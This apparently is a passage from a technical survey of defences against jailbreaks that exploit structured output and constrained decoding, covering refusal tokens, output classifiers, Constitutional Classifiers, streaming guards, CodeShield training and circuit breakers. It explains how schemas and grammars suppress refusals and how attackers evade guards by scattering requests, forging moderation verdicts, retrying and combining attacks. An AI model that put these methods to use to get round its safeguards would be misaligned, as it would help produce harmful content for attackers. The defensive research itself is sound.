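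To test for cause and effect, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten components of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal's opening word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling ten random components had little effect, so choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though the change was small and even smaller in Qwen. The instruction to answer with a letter was the decisive part of the prompt. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the options matter more, perhaps because all of their options were harmful.

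This experiment applied no mask to either model, so both could have refused at any time. If a server had added a refusal path to a schema, Llama would hardly ever have taken it.

Forced text can have the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Phi-3.5-MoE, a forced agreement to help barely reduced refusals in ordinary prose, but JSON roughly halved them and EnumAttack's fixed text eliminated them. An option to refuse that stayed open throughout decoding would therefore have worked nearly every time in prose, about half the time in JSON and never against EnumAttack. Refusing at the first token might work better, because the model hasn't yet written any of the forced text. But the model would have to recognise the harm from the request alone, and EnumAttack's prompt looks harmless unless the model also sees the schema.

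*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested an exit under a real token mask, but with unanswerable questions rather than harmful ones. In one task, five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to describe the reaction to a social media post without seeing any replies. They could choose "insufficient evidence" or leave fields empty. In about 200 trials, they never did either in the three most important fields, and did so only 12 times in a fourth.

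GPT-5.5 behaved very differently, at least without a mask. It invented a reaction in 2% of trials when answering in prose, 100% when the requested JSON had no exit, and 0% when the JSON had one. Usman and Chen and colleagues therefore agree that an exit can work very well for a capable model and hardly at all for a small one. If a model no longer refuses, something else has to stop the harmful output, such as a classifier that interrupts the reply or training that teaches the model to write something harmless.

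### Software that expects valid data

Constrained decoding is useful because it guarantees output that matches the schema. That guarantee doesn't cover refusals, so the receiving program has to check for one before it reads the data. Anthropic returns refusals with status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code could try to read a refusal as a booking.

Refusals can also remove the cases that matter most. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model had to label 200 items in a fixed format, and 192 of its outputs were valid. The other eight were refusals or messages encouraging someone to seek help, and all eight came from the 22 items marked as harmful and related to self-harm. A program that skipped invalid outputs would have lost only 4% of all items but 36% of those 22. A service that labels dangerous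 messages should send refused ones to a person.

Automatic retries can also undermine a refusal. Many programs repeat a request when the output is invalid, which makes sense for a passing fault but gives a model that has refused more chances to comply. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The program should therefore treat a refusal as final, and the hosting company should limit repeats of refused requests, since an attacker can retry too.

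Late refusals are also a problem for programs that use each field as it arrives, because the program may already have displayed or acted on the earlier fields. Waiting for the whole reply avoids this but is slower.

### The missing comparison

Papers on attacks against OpenAI's models report the attack success rate only with a refusal path in place. Without results from the same interface with no refusal path, we can't tell whether the path stopped a few attacks or none. The papers also don't report how often the models returned the refusal value, which would at least show whether they used it.

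The closest comparison is between the standard and narrowed Python grammars that Zhang, Lu and Li tried on GPT-5. The harmless reply that the narrowed grammar excluded was a program that did nothing, which is not an explicit refusal. Removing it raised ASR by 15 points and the share of requests that produced working malicious code from 44.0% to 53.7%. Keeping a single harmless reply available therefore reduced successful attacks, but ASR was still above 50%.

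Researchers could test this defence directly and fairly simply by training an open-weight model to use a reserved refusal token. They would then run EnumAttack, DictAttack and the code-grammar attack with three masks: one that blocks the token, one that allows it only at the start and one that always allows it. They would also need to run ordinary requests through all three to count mistaken refusals. The results would help hosting companies decide what to build, but the token wouldn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can block it.

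## Classifying the output after decoding

If a harmful request gets past the earlier checks and the model doesn't refuse it, a guard model on the hosting company's server can still read the answer before anyone else does. This output check looks for harmful content in the answer, so it works the same way wherever the attacker hid the request. Nobody seems to have published an attack success rate (ASR) for EnumAttack or DictAttack with an output check in place. In the closest large test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, cut the ASR of other jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% by checking both the input and the output.

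### Why the hiding place matters less

EnumAttack, DictAttack and the code-grammar attack put the harmful request in different places, but all three succeed only if the model writes something harmful, which a guard can look for in the output.

*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies jailbreaks that hide a request in an image. A text-only guard caught none of these requests, but it caught 67% to 90% once the researchers had recovered the text. All five guards in the study screened inputs, and the paper notes that a monitor on the response could catch the harmful output instead.

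An attacker can also disguise the answer, for instance by having the model replace revealing words with harmless ones, but this makes the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks that break up the request and disguise the output. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other lowered it to 49%. The gap suggests that some disguises degrade answers much less than others, so attackers may find better ones.

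### From JSON to a verdict

Guard models mostly learn from conversations, so the server should turn a structured reply back into ordinary text before checking it:

1. Parse the JSON, including any part of a reply that ended early.
2. Write out the fields in order, with their names, and decode any letters written as numeric codes.
3. Have the guard judge each long field separately.
4. Have it judge the whole text, with the prompt and schema as context.
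5. Release the reply, remove the offending field or block everything.

Suppose the restaurant's assistant writes this message about the surprise party:

```json
{ "to": "Maria", "day": "Friday", "event": "surprise party" }
```

The fields "To: Maria", "Day: Friday" and "Event: surprise party" give the secret away only when read together. A joint check on the prompt and schema would have to predict this combined meaning before decoding, whereas an output check can examine the text after the target model has combined the fields. Judging long fields separately is still useful, because the guard could miss one harmful field among pages of harmless text.

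Removing a field may make the reply violate the schema. If "event" allows only the value "surprise party", the server can't replace that value with "[removed]", so it has to block the reply and signal a refusal. If the reply is an agent's instruction to a tool, the check has to finish before the tool runs.

Rewriting JSON as prose seems to have little effect on a guard's verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote each action as one plain sentence containing the same values. With guards that accept free text, this changed at most about 3% more verdicts than a meaningless edit such as adding spaces. Four specialised guards rejected the sentences because they accept only structured records, so the server has to use a format its guard accepts.

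The output may also contain instructions aimed at the guard. *TrajGuard* (2026) tells its judge to treat the user's query and the reply as untrusted, not to follow instructions in either, and to base its decision mainly on the reply.

### Checking at the end or along the way

The simplest output check runs once, after the last token. If the server holds the reply until then, it can block a harmful reply before the user sees any of it, but the user sees nothing while the model is writing. If the server streams the reply, the user may have read all of it before the check flags it.

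A streaming check runs during generation. At its finest, as *FreoStream* (2026) defines it, the guard judges every new token in the light of the request and the reply so far, then lets generation continue or stops it. Such a guard often has to judge half a sentence without knowing how it ends. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check whole sentences or clauses instead. The server holds back each piece until the guard has passed it, while the model carries on writing the next one. They calculated the added delay for an average reply of 160 tokens, divided into 16 pieces:

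| Method | Guard calls | Added delay | Unchecked text the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 1 | 36 ms | All of it, unless the server holds it back |
| Model pauses for each check | 16 | 576 ms | None |
| Model writes on during each check | 16 | 36 ms | None |

One guard call takes 36 milliseconds. At up to 160 tokens a second, the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to generate the next piece, so only the final check adds delay. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation, but they weaken Zhang, Lu and Li's argument for leaving out checks at the time of use because of latency. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a faster guard, with only 0.3 billion parameters and up to 16.6 times lower latency than guards built on language models. It ranked second on average at judging replies.

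Stopping early also saves computing time. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. On the five test sets, its first alarm came after an average of between 5% and 27% of the reply.

Repeated checks cause more false alarms, because a guard that checks a safe reply 16 times has 16 chances to stop it by mistake. SentGuard wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe replies on average. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 wrongly stopped about 18% and Llama Guard 3 about 23%. Llama Guard 3's rate reached 59% on the test set that SentGuard's developers built. The test sets focus on sensitive subjects, so the rates on everyday traffic should be lower.

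*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can intervene before the harm appears. A schema should make these forecasts easier because it fixes part of the text in advance, but nobody seems to have tried using one this way.

Most programs can't use JSON until it is complete, so holding back the whole reply and checking it once adds almost no delay. That seems the better default for structured output. Checking each field as it is completed suits programs that display or act on fields as they arrive.

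Whichever method a company uses, it also has to test the software around the classifier. One of Sharma and colleagues' testers appeared to have found a complete jailbreak because a bug was sending users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Anthropic already runs a streaming check. Its *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, since Claude 4, the stop reason "refusal" has meant that a classifier intervened, while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. The customer receives whatever the model had written before the classifier intervened, so the customer's program has to discard that fragment. Anthropic also offers to retry refused requests automatically on another Claude model, which is safe for a harmful request only if the second model has an equally good guard.

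### What the studies of structured attacks leave out

Zhang and colleagues give output checks one paragraph in their CCS paper. They object to the delay, cost and false positives, and say that OpenAI and Google often leave such checks out. They also argue that some attacks produce the same output as legitimate safety research. They did not test an output check against either of their attacks.

The scoring method used for DictAttack suggests that an output classifier could work. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o labelled the reply harmful. GPT-4o therefore flagged the output of every successful DictAttack request, though it had flagged only 24.2% of DictAttack requests when given the prompt and schema. This isn't a detection rate, because success was defined by GPT-4o's verdict. The judge was presumably also given the original harmful request, which a guard wouldn't have, and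 nobody measured how often it would flag harmless replies.

In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied a related attack that rewrites a harmful request as a JSON schema, a database query or another formal notation. The rewritten request goes into the prompt, and no mask constrains the reply. They prepared eight versions of each of 159 requests. A single version succeeded 48% of the time on average, but when all eight were tried, at least one succeeded 93% of the time.

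All the defences the researchers tested change the model itself. Two versions of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training complied with about 90% or more of requests once the researchers chose an encoding that a small model could read. OpenAI's o1, which reasons about safety rules before answering, complied with 46.5% after one version and 77.9% after four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B complied with every request.

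Yoosuf and colleagues sent requests to the larger models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many hosts. OpenRouter, the hosts and the developers can each apply filters, but the attacks still succeeded. The researchers couldn't find out which filters were running or whether any read the output, so their results don't show how well output checks work. The results do show that a fairly small model can recognise harm in replies to structured requests. The judge, a 13-billion-parameter model that was given the original request, largely agreed with two people who reviewed 100 replies.

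Comparing attack success rates across these papers is an unreliable way to rank defences. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that changing either the judge or the number of attempts changed the ranking of the attacks they compared.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thorough tests of output checks come from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate example conversations from it. They added translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on this data, one for the input and one for the output. After every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the server stops the reply when the score passes a threshold.

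Outside testers first tried to break a prototype, with up to $15,000 offered for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

An improved version covered only chemical weapons. Against methods missing from its training data, it cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

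These figures don't show how much the output classifier contributed. Better evidence comes from a random tenth of the prompts that the testers had sent to the prototype. With safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the other layers missed. The output classifier would have to stop a larger share of schema attacks by itself, because an input classifier that reads only the prompt would miss nearly all of these attacks.

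The newer system replaces the separate classifiers for requests and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then the reply in batches, using the whole conversation as context. Cunningham and colleagues had found that testers could beat the separate classifiers by scattering a request through a long text, such as computer code, and having the model reassemble it. DictAttack uses much the same idea. Testers also disguised replies so that they made sense only alongside the request. Scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it tended to put the pieces back together.

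Running this classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so the final version starts with a probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity as it writes and adds almost no computation. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't stop a reply. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the server combines the two scores.

| System | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost (2025 design = 100) |
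|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The system in the first row is a later version of the 2025 design, which is why it refused less traffic than the original.

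The savings in compute are clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the rates come from very few jailbreaks (13, 2, 5 and 1) and the systems guarded different models. If the exchange classifier were no better than the 2025 design, testers would still have had about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer jailbreaks.

A refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million legitimate requests, is very low. The classifiers achieve this partly because they cover only a few kinds of weapon. A guard covering every category of harm in SORRY-Bench could mistake more harmless subjects for harmful ones. Even the 2025 version wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than other questions.

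The reported results do not cover attacks through a schema. The exchange classifier should still work fairly well against these attacks, since it reads the text of the reply. The probe is a bigger risk because it was trained on the model's internal activity in ordinary conversations, and forced text may produce patterns that were absent from that training. A hosting company would have to retest the probe with schemas before relying on it.

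### Guards that read structured actions

Demirkiran and Ernstberger provide the best current figures for guards that judge JSON directly. Their test included 718 actions, 512 of them harmful, from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask AI agents to do harmful things. Each guard received the actions as JSON tool calls.

| Guard | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
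| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the user's request | 76% | 18% |
| StepGuard | 83% | 32% |
| TS-Guard | 98% | 48% |

All of these false-positive rates would be too high for a public service, though the harmless actions come from a benchmark designed around harm. Gemini did far better on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, where the harm comes from instructions planted in the agent's data. It caught 98% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones.

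Showing Gemini the user's request raised its detection rate for harmful AgentHarm actions by 7 percentage points without raising its false-positive rate. Removing only the agent's explanation of what it was doing made no difference, but removing it along with the request lowered the detection rate by a further 4.4 points. A reply under a strict schema often has no room for an explanation, so it is more important to show the guard the prompt and the schema. These results concern harmful actions, and harmful information in a text field might be easier or harder to judge.

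### Replies that look like safety audits

Zhang and colleagues' main objection is that a check on the output can't always tell an attack from honest work. Suppose a restaurant keeps the recipe for its house sauce secret. The manager uses a model to check draft messages for leaks, and the output repeats each draft before giving a verdict:

```json
{
  "question": "What is in the house sauce?",
  "answer": "Tomato, anchovy and orange peel",
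  "verdict": "leak"
}
```

Researchers who audit harmful answers may have a legitimate reason to produce the same output that an outsider could get by having the model write the answer itself. A guard that sees only the output must treat all such outputs alike. If a share *ρ* of them comes from attacks, the guard is wrong about a share 1 − *ρ* if it blocks them and *ρ* if it releases them.

This reasoning is correct, but a hosting company's guard can also examine the prompt and schema. The manager's request already contained the recipe, whereas the model supplied it to the outsider. The server can therefore check what the output adds to the prompt and schema, which is a verdict in an audit and the harmful answer in a successful attack. An attacker can copy the layout of an audit but can't include an answer they don't have in the request.

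The guard has to judge whether the reply contains new harmful information, which is harder than matching text. Comparing exact strings wouldn't be enough, since an auditor may ask for a summary or translation. An attacker might also supply a flawed answer and ask the model to correct it, and the few changed words would then be the harmful ones. Nobody seems to have measured how well guards can make this judgement.

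A stated purpose is much weaker evidence. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to harmful requests that asked only why someone might make such a request, for a teaching slide. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56% of the requests it had blocked before. Some of those new verdicts may have been right, since the question had changed. That explanation is less convincing for Llama Guard 3. When the text called phishing emails training examples, the model missed 62% of those it had previously flagged.

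In tests on Jev, a commercial classifier, inserting a data field with a forged verdict from a moderation service got 24% of flagged phishing emails past it, and adding a second forged verdict raised this to 29%. Fields containing only a claim of authority didn't work. These tests were on inputs, but an attacker's schema could put similar fields in the output. A guard should therefore ignore any verdict inside the text it is judging.

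Information about the customer is harder to forge. A hosting company could vet research groups and apply a higher threshold to their accounts, which would avoid many false alarms. But someone who stole or misused such an account would also benefit from the higher threshold, so the company would still need to compare the output with the request.

Even in a real audit, releasing the quoted text may not be acceptable. A researcher who supplied the text learns nothing new from getting it back. But if a tool's supplier wrote the schema, the output may show a user a threat or fraudulent message they have never seen. The judge in *TrajGuard* classifies any reply with usable guidance for wrongdoing as unsafe, and would presumably block the output in both cases.

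The server could often leave the quotation out. An auditing program already has the answer it sent and needs only the verdict. The server could return the verdict with a reference to the original text, and the program could combine them. The interface would have to change, because the reply would no longer match the customer's schema.

### Recording what the schema forced

Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a record of which tokens the schema forced and which the model chose. In the restaurant example, the record would mark the manager's recipe as forced and the outsider's as chosen, even though the outputs are identical. Their proposal is one sentence long. They did not build such a record, and nobody seems to have published results for one.

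The decoder already has most of what it needs. At each step it knows the allowed mass α(*h*), the model's own probability *p* for the token it writes and the probability *q* after masking. Since *q* = *p*/α,

$$\log\frac{1}{p(v \mid h)} = \log\frac{1}{\alpha(h)} + \log\frac{1}{q(v \mid h)}.$$

The left side measures how unlikely the token was under the model without a schema. On the right, the first term is the part due to the mask, and the second is the part due to the choice among permitted tokens. The table applies the formula to a booking, using made-up probabilities and treating each piece of text as one token.

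| Text | What the schema allows | *p* | α | *q* | Mask's share | Choice's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | Only this | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| "terrace" | Three options | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| "Near", in a note | Almost any text | 0.196 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

The schema forced the model to output the brace. It also listed "terrace" as an option, which the model chose. The model wrote "Near" almost freely.

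The probabilities alone can't show where text came from. *q* is close to 1 when the model can easily predict the next word of a note, although nothing forced that word, and α is close to 1 when the schema forces a word the model would have written anyway. The decoder therefore also has to record what the schema allowed. It should count possible strings rather than tokens, because the mask may permit several ways of dividing a single constant into tokens. Storing a label and one number per token should add little overhead.

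The guard would receive the reply with each passage labelled as forced, picked from a list or freely written. It would look for harm mainly in what the model wrote, using the forced text as context. In a DictAttack reply, for example, the harmful answer would be labelled "freely written". The server has to keep these labels separate from the reply, or an attacker could forge them as easily as a moderation verdict.

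A guard can't ignore the text that the decoder forced. A freely written "yes" may be harmful after one forced question and harmless after another, and forced text from a tool's supplier can itself harm the user. A record of which text was forced also doesn't help when a researcher puts a quotation in the prompt and asks the model to copy it, because the model writes every word of the copy freely. The guard can only tell that none of it is new by comparing it with the prompt.

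## Training models to stay harmless when they cannot refuse

The code-grammar attack pairs an openly harmful request with an ordinary grammar, so checking the grammar does not reveal the attack. A guard on the prompt or the finished code could still catch it, but people who run open-weight models can switch that guard off, leaving only the model's training as a defence. Zhang, Lu and Li trained three small models to write harmless, unrelated code whenever a grammar prevented them from refusing. This cut the attack success rate from 67–84% to 6–8%. They did not test the method on larger models or with JSON schemas.

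### How much an ordinary grammar changes

The researchers call the attack CodeSpear and the defence CodeShield. They sent ten models 502 requests for malicious code from two public sets, RMCBench (182) and MalwareBench (320), with and without a standard Python grammar constraining the output. A language model judged each reply on two measures. Attack success rate (ASR) counts code that carries out any part of a request, while a stricter measure counts only code that does what the request asked for.

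| Models | ASR, no grammar | ASR, Python grammar | Does what was asked, no grammar | Does what was asked, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five reached through a company's interface | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The local models are versions of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The hosted ones are GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and two MiniMax models. Newer models have replaced all ten.

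The rise is larger for the hosted models mainly because they complied less often to begin with. In both groups, the grammar turned about three in five failed requests into successes, net of any that went the other way. This fits the explanation that the mask works by removing refusals.

Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. On RMCBench, the grammar raised the ASR from 20.3% to 85.5% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 60.3% to 63.4% for LLaMA3-8B. On MalwareBench, the grammar made LLaMA3-8B comply more often, but the share of its replies that did what was asked fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. C++ and Java grammars also raised the ASR on the two models they were tested on. Of six other jailbreaks tested on the local models, only one, designed for code models, raised both measures on average.

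### GPT-5's empty program

Under the Python grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often answered a malicious request with a program that does nothing. This reply is harmless and valid Python, so these models could decline in code. It isn't clear whether OpenAI trained them to do this. They may have learned it from ordinary code, where programmers often leave an empty placeholder for unfinished work.

The weakness is that the reply always takes the same form, which a grammar can forbid. Narrowing the grammar slightly could therefore raise GPT-5's attack success rate on RMCBench from 55.5% to 70.3%. On MalwareBench, the stricter measure, the share of replies that did what was asked, rose only from 19.1% to 22.5%. A refusal written as a code comment would have the same weakness, because a grammar can forbid comments too.

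### How CodeShield works

CodeShield trains a model to rank three kinds of reply to a malicious request. A refusal in ordinary language comes first, harmless code that has nothing to do with the request comes second, and harmful code comes last. Suppose a restaurant's assistant must not reveal a surprise party, and somebody asks it for a program that emails the secret to Maria. If the model can write prose, it should refuse. If a Python grammar prevents that, it should write something like this:

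```python
def to_fahrenheit(celsius):
    return celsius * 9 / 5 + 32
```

The training data consists of pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. Zhang, Lu and Li built them as follows:

1. They took 744 requests for malicious code from a public safety dataset and had a language model expand them to 2,000.
2. The same language model wrote a refusal for each request.
3. The model they were about to train answered each request under the Python grammar, which supplied the harmful code.
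4. For each request, they drew five pieces of code at random from a large public collection of ordinary programming tasks.
5. Each piece of harmless code went into two pairs. In one, the refusal is better than the harmless code. In the other, the harmless code is better than the harmful code.

That makes ten pairs per request, or 20,000 in all. The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better reply in each pair. It minimises the loss

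$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u(x, y^{+}) - u(x, y^{-})\big)\Big], \qquad u(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ the better reply and *y*⁻ the worse one. *P*θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and *P*ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The score *u* measures how much more likely training has made a reply, and the constant β sets how heavily that change counts. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a number from 0 to 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

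At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both scores are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the difference in scores becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The middle rank matters because a mask keeps the relative odds of whatever it allows. The table uses made-up probabilities and treats each kind of reply as a single choice.

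| Kind of reply | Trained only to refuse | Trained with CodeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Harmless code | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Harmful code | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Chance of harmful code once the mask excludes refusals | 90% | 5% |

Without a grammar, the two models look equally safe because each refuses 98% of the time. The grammar prevents refusal, so safety then depends only on how likely each model is to write harmless rather than harmful code. Ordinary refusal training doesn't directly teach that preference.

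The harmless code has to vary in structure, or an attacker could write a grammar that excludes it as easily as one that excludes GPT-5's empty program. Random samples from a large collection contain functions, loops, calculations and much else, so a grammar that excluded all of this would also exclude most of what a malicious program needs. As the researchers raised the number of samples per request from one to ten, the ASR tended to fall and coding ability hardly changed.

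### Results with and without the grammar

To see what the harmless code contributes, Zhang, Lu and Li also trained a version of each model only to refuse. This version used the same requests and loss, but paired each refusal directly with harmful code. The figures are average ASRs over the two sets of requests.

| Model | Python grammar | Original model | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
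| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Off | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | On | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Off | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | On | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Off | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | On | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Refusal-only training worked well on two of the models when they could write prose, but it left an ASR of 45% to 77% when the grammar was on. It still lowered the ASR somewhat, probably because its pairs also marked harmful code as the worse reply. CodeShield did far better with the same requests and training settings, so the harmless code seems to account for most of the difference.

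After CodeShield training, Qwen2.5-7B was safer with the grammar than without it. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time with the grammar and 22.6% without it, so an attacker would leave it out. One possible reason is that all the harmful replies in training came from constrained decoding, so they consisted of code alone. Without a grammar, a model often starts a harmful reply with a sentence of explanation, and the training pairs contained no such replies to penalise. CodeShield can undo the extra harm that a grammar causes, but this model also needed better ordinary refusal training.

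The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about CodeShield. For each request, a second language model read the reply and rewrote the grammar to exclude any harmless code it found, for up to ten rounds. The highest ASR was 12.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B on RMCBench, up from 7.9% with the standard grammar. ASR rose in four of the six combinations of model and test set and fell in the other two.

This test probably understates the risk, because it scored only the reply from the final round. A real attacker would keep a harmful reply from any round. If each round had a 5% chance of success and the rounds were independent, 40% of requests would succeed at least once in ten rounds. The rounds are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure should be lower than 40%, but it could well be higher than 12.6%. The attacker in the test also changed only the grammar, without adding a jailbreak to the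 prompt.

CodeShield's effect on coding ability varied by model. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt, averaged over two standard sets of programming problems, fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for LLaMA3-8B and from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA3-8B scored slightly lower, 45.2%, after refusal-only training, so the harmless code probably did not cause its decline. All the CodeShield models received extra training on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks, which may explain Qwen2.5-7B's improvement.

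These problems are ordinary exercises, so they don't show what happens to legitimate requests that sound dangerous. A security engineer who asks for a tool to scan their own network might get a temperature converter instead. The paper gives no false-positive rate for such requests.

The researchers checked the language model that judged the replies by rating 100 random replies themselves. They agreed with it on 87% for the ASR criterion and 85% for the stricter one. A 13% disagreement rate can't explain a fall from 83% to 5.6%, but it is more than twice the 5.6% that remained, so small differences between the low figures mean little.

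### Circuit breakers

Another way to protect a model that can't refuse is to disrupt the process that produces harmful text. Each layer of a model represents the text it reads and writes as a long list of numbers, called an internal state. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the internal states associated with harmful text no longer resemble those needed to continue it. The output then tends to break down into nonsense, whether or not the model can refuse.

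Their training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original on two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. Write *r*₀ for the original model's state and *r* for the new model's state. For a harmful text *x*ₛ and an ordinary text *x*ᵣ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_0(x_s),\, r(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \lVert r_0(x_r) - r(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new state on harmful text away from the old one until the two are at right angles, and then stops. The second term keeps the states on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts weight to the second until both count equally.

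Models that already refuse seldom produce harmful answers to learn from, so the researchers trained on harmful answers with the requests removed. The model therefore learned to react to harmful text in its own reply, regardless of how it got there, which makes the method promising against schemas. When the researchers forced the opening of a harmful answer into the reply, the model's internal states changed sharply before it had written a word of its own.

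On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the attack success rate of such forced openings from 84.9% to 3.3%. In a test closer to structured output, the server forced the model to begin its reply with a function name, and circuit breakers reduced harmful function calls by more than 80%. The share of ordinary conversations that the model wrongly refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original tests may have overstated the method's robustness.

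### Circuit breakers against schema attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers against their own schema attacks. They used the first 50 AdvBench requests and real constrained decoding. They compared these attacks with AutoDAN-Turbo, the prompt-only jailbreak they also used to test the joint check.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
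| AutoDAN-Turbo (prompt only) | 82% | 6% |
| EnumAttack | 84% | 32% |
| DictAttack | 24% | 14% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo and EnumAttack combined | 94% | 78% |

Circuit breakers stopped most EnumAttack requests, which no prompt guard did. The attack still succeeded on 16 of 50 requests (32%), so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 46%.

The combined attack produced the most worrying result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo's wording kept the model out of the internal states that trigger the circuit breakers, and that the schema then made it continue step by step. They report no measurements of those states during this attack, so the explanation remains a guess. The result still suggests that testing a defence against either kind of attack alone can make it look much stronger than it is, and CodeShield has not yet been tested against both together.

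The DictAttack figures are weak evidence about circuit breakers, because Llama-3-8B usually couldn't reassemble the request even with no defence. That limitation probably explains most of the failed attacks in both columns. The drop from 24% to 14% is also only five requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. A meaningful test would add circuit breakers to a model on which DictAttack normally succeeds, such as one as capable as GPT-5, but outside researchers can't add them to a proprietary model.

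When circuit breakers did stop EnumAttack, the model filled the schema's fields with meaningless fragments instead of refusing, partly because the mask blocks the end-of-reply token until the output is complete. With simple schemas, the model with circuit breakers still handled harmless requests, producing valid output for all 50 on a two-field schema and all 50 on a moderately nested one.

With DictAttack's harder schema, neither model completed a valid reply to harmless requests in 50 attempts. The original model's output broke off after an average of 3,600 characters, while the version with circuit breakers wrote about 10,700 on average and 150,000 in the worst case. A server therefore needs a firm limit on output length, or an attacker could use such schemas to waste its computing time.

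A hosting company could replace the nonsense with a proper refusal. Zou and colleagues point out that a simple classifier could monitor the model's internal states, detect when a circuit breaker has acted and stop the reply. The server would then return its separate refusal value. They also tested classifiers that detect harmful states in a model without circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B, the better one reduced the average ASR across plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. But these classifiers run outside the model, so anyone running an open-weight model can remove them.

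### Refusals that start later in the reply

Other researchers have tried to extend ordinary refusals beyond the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 256 examples, half of the time inserting the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This taught the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. With forced openings of 5 to 40 tokens, the training reduced the attack success rate from 42–57% to 3–5%.

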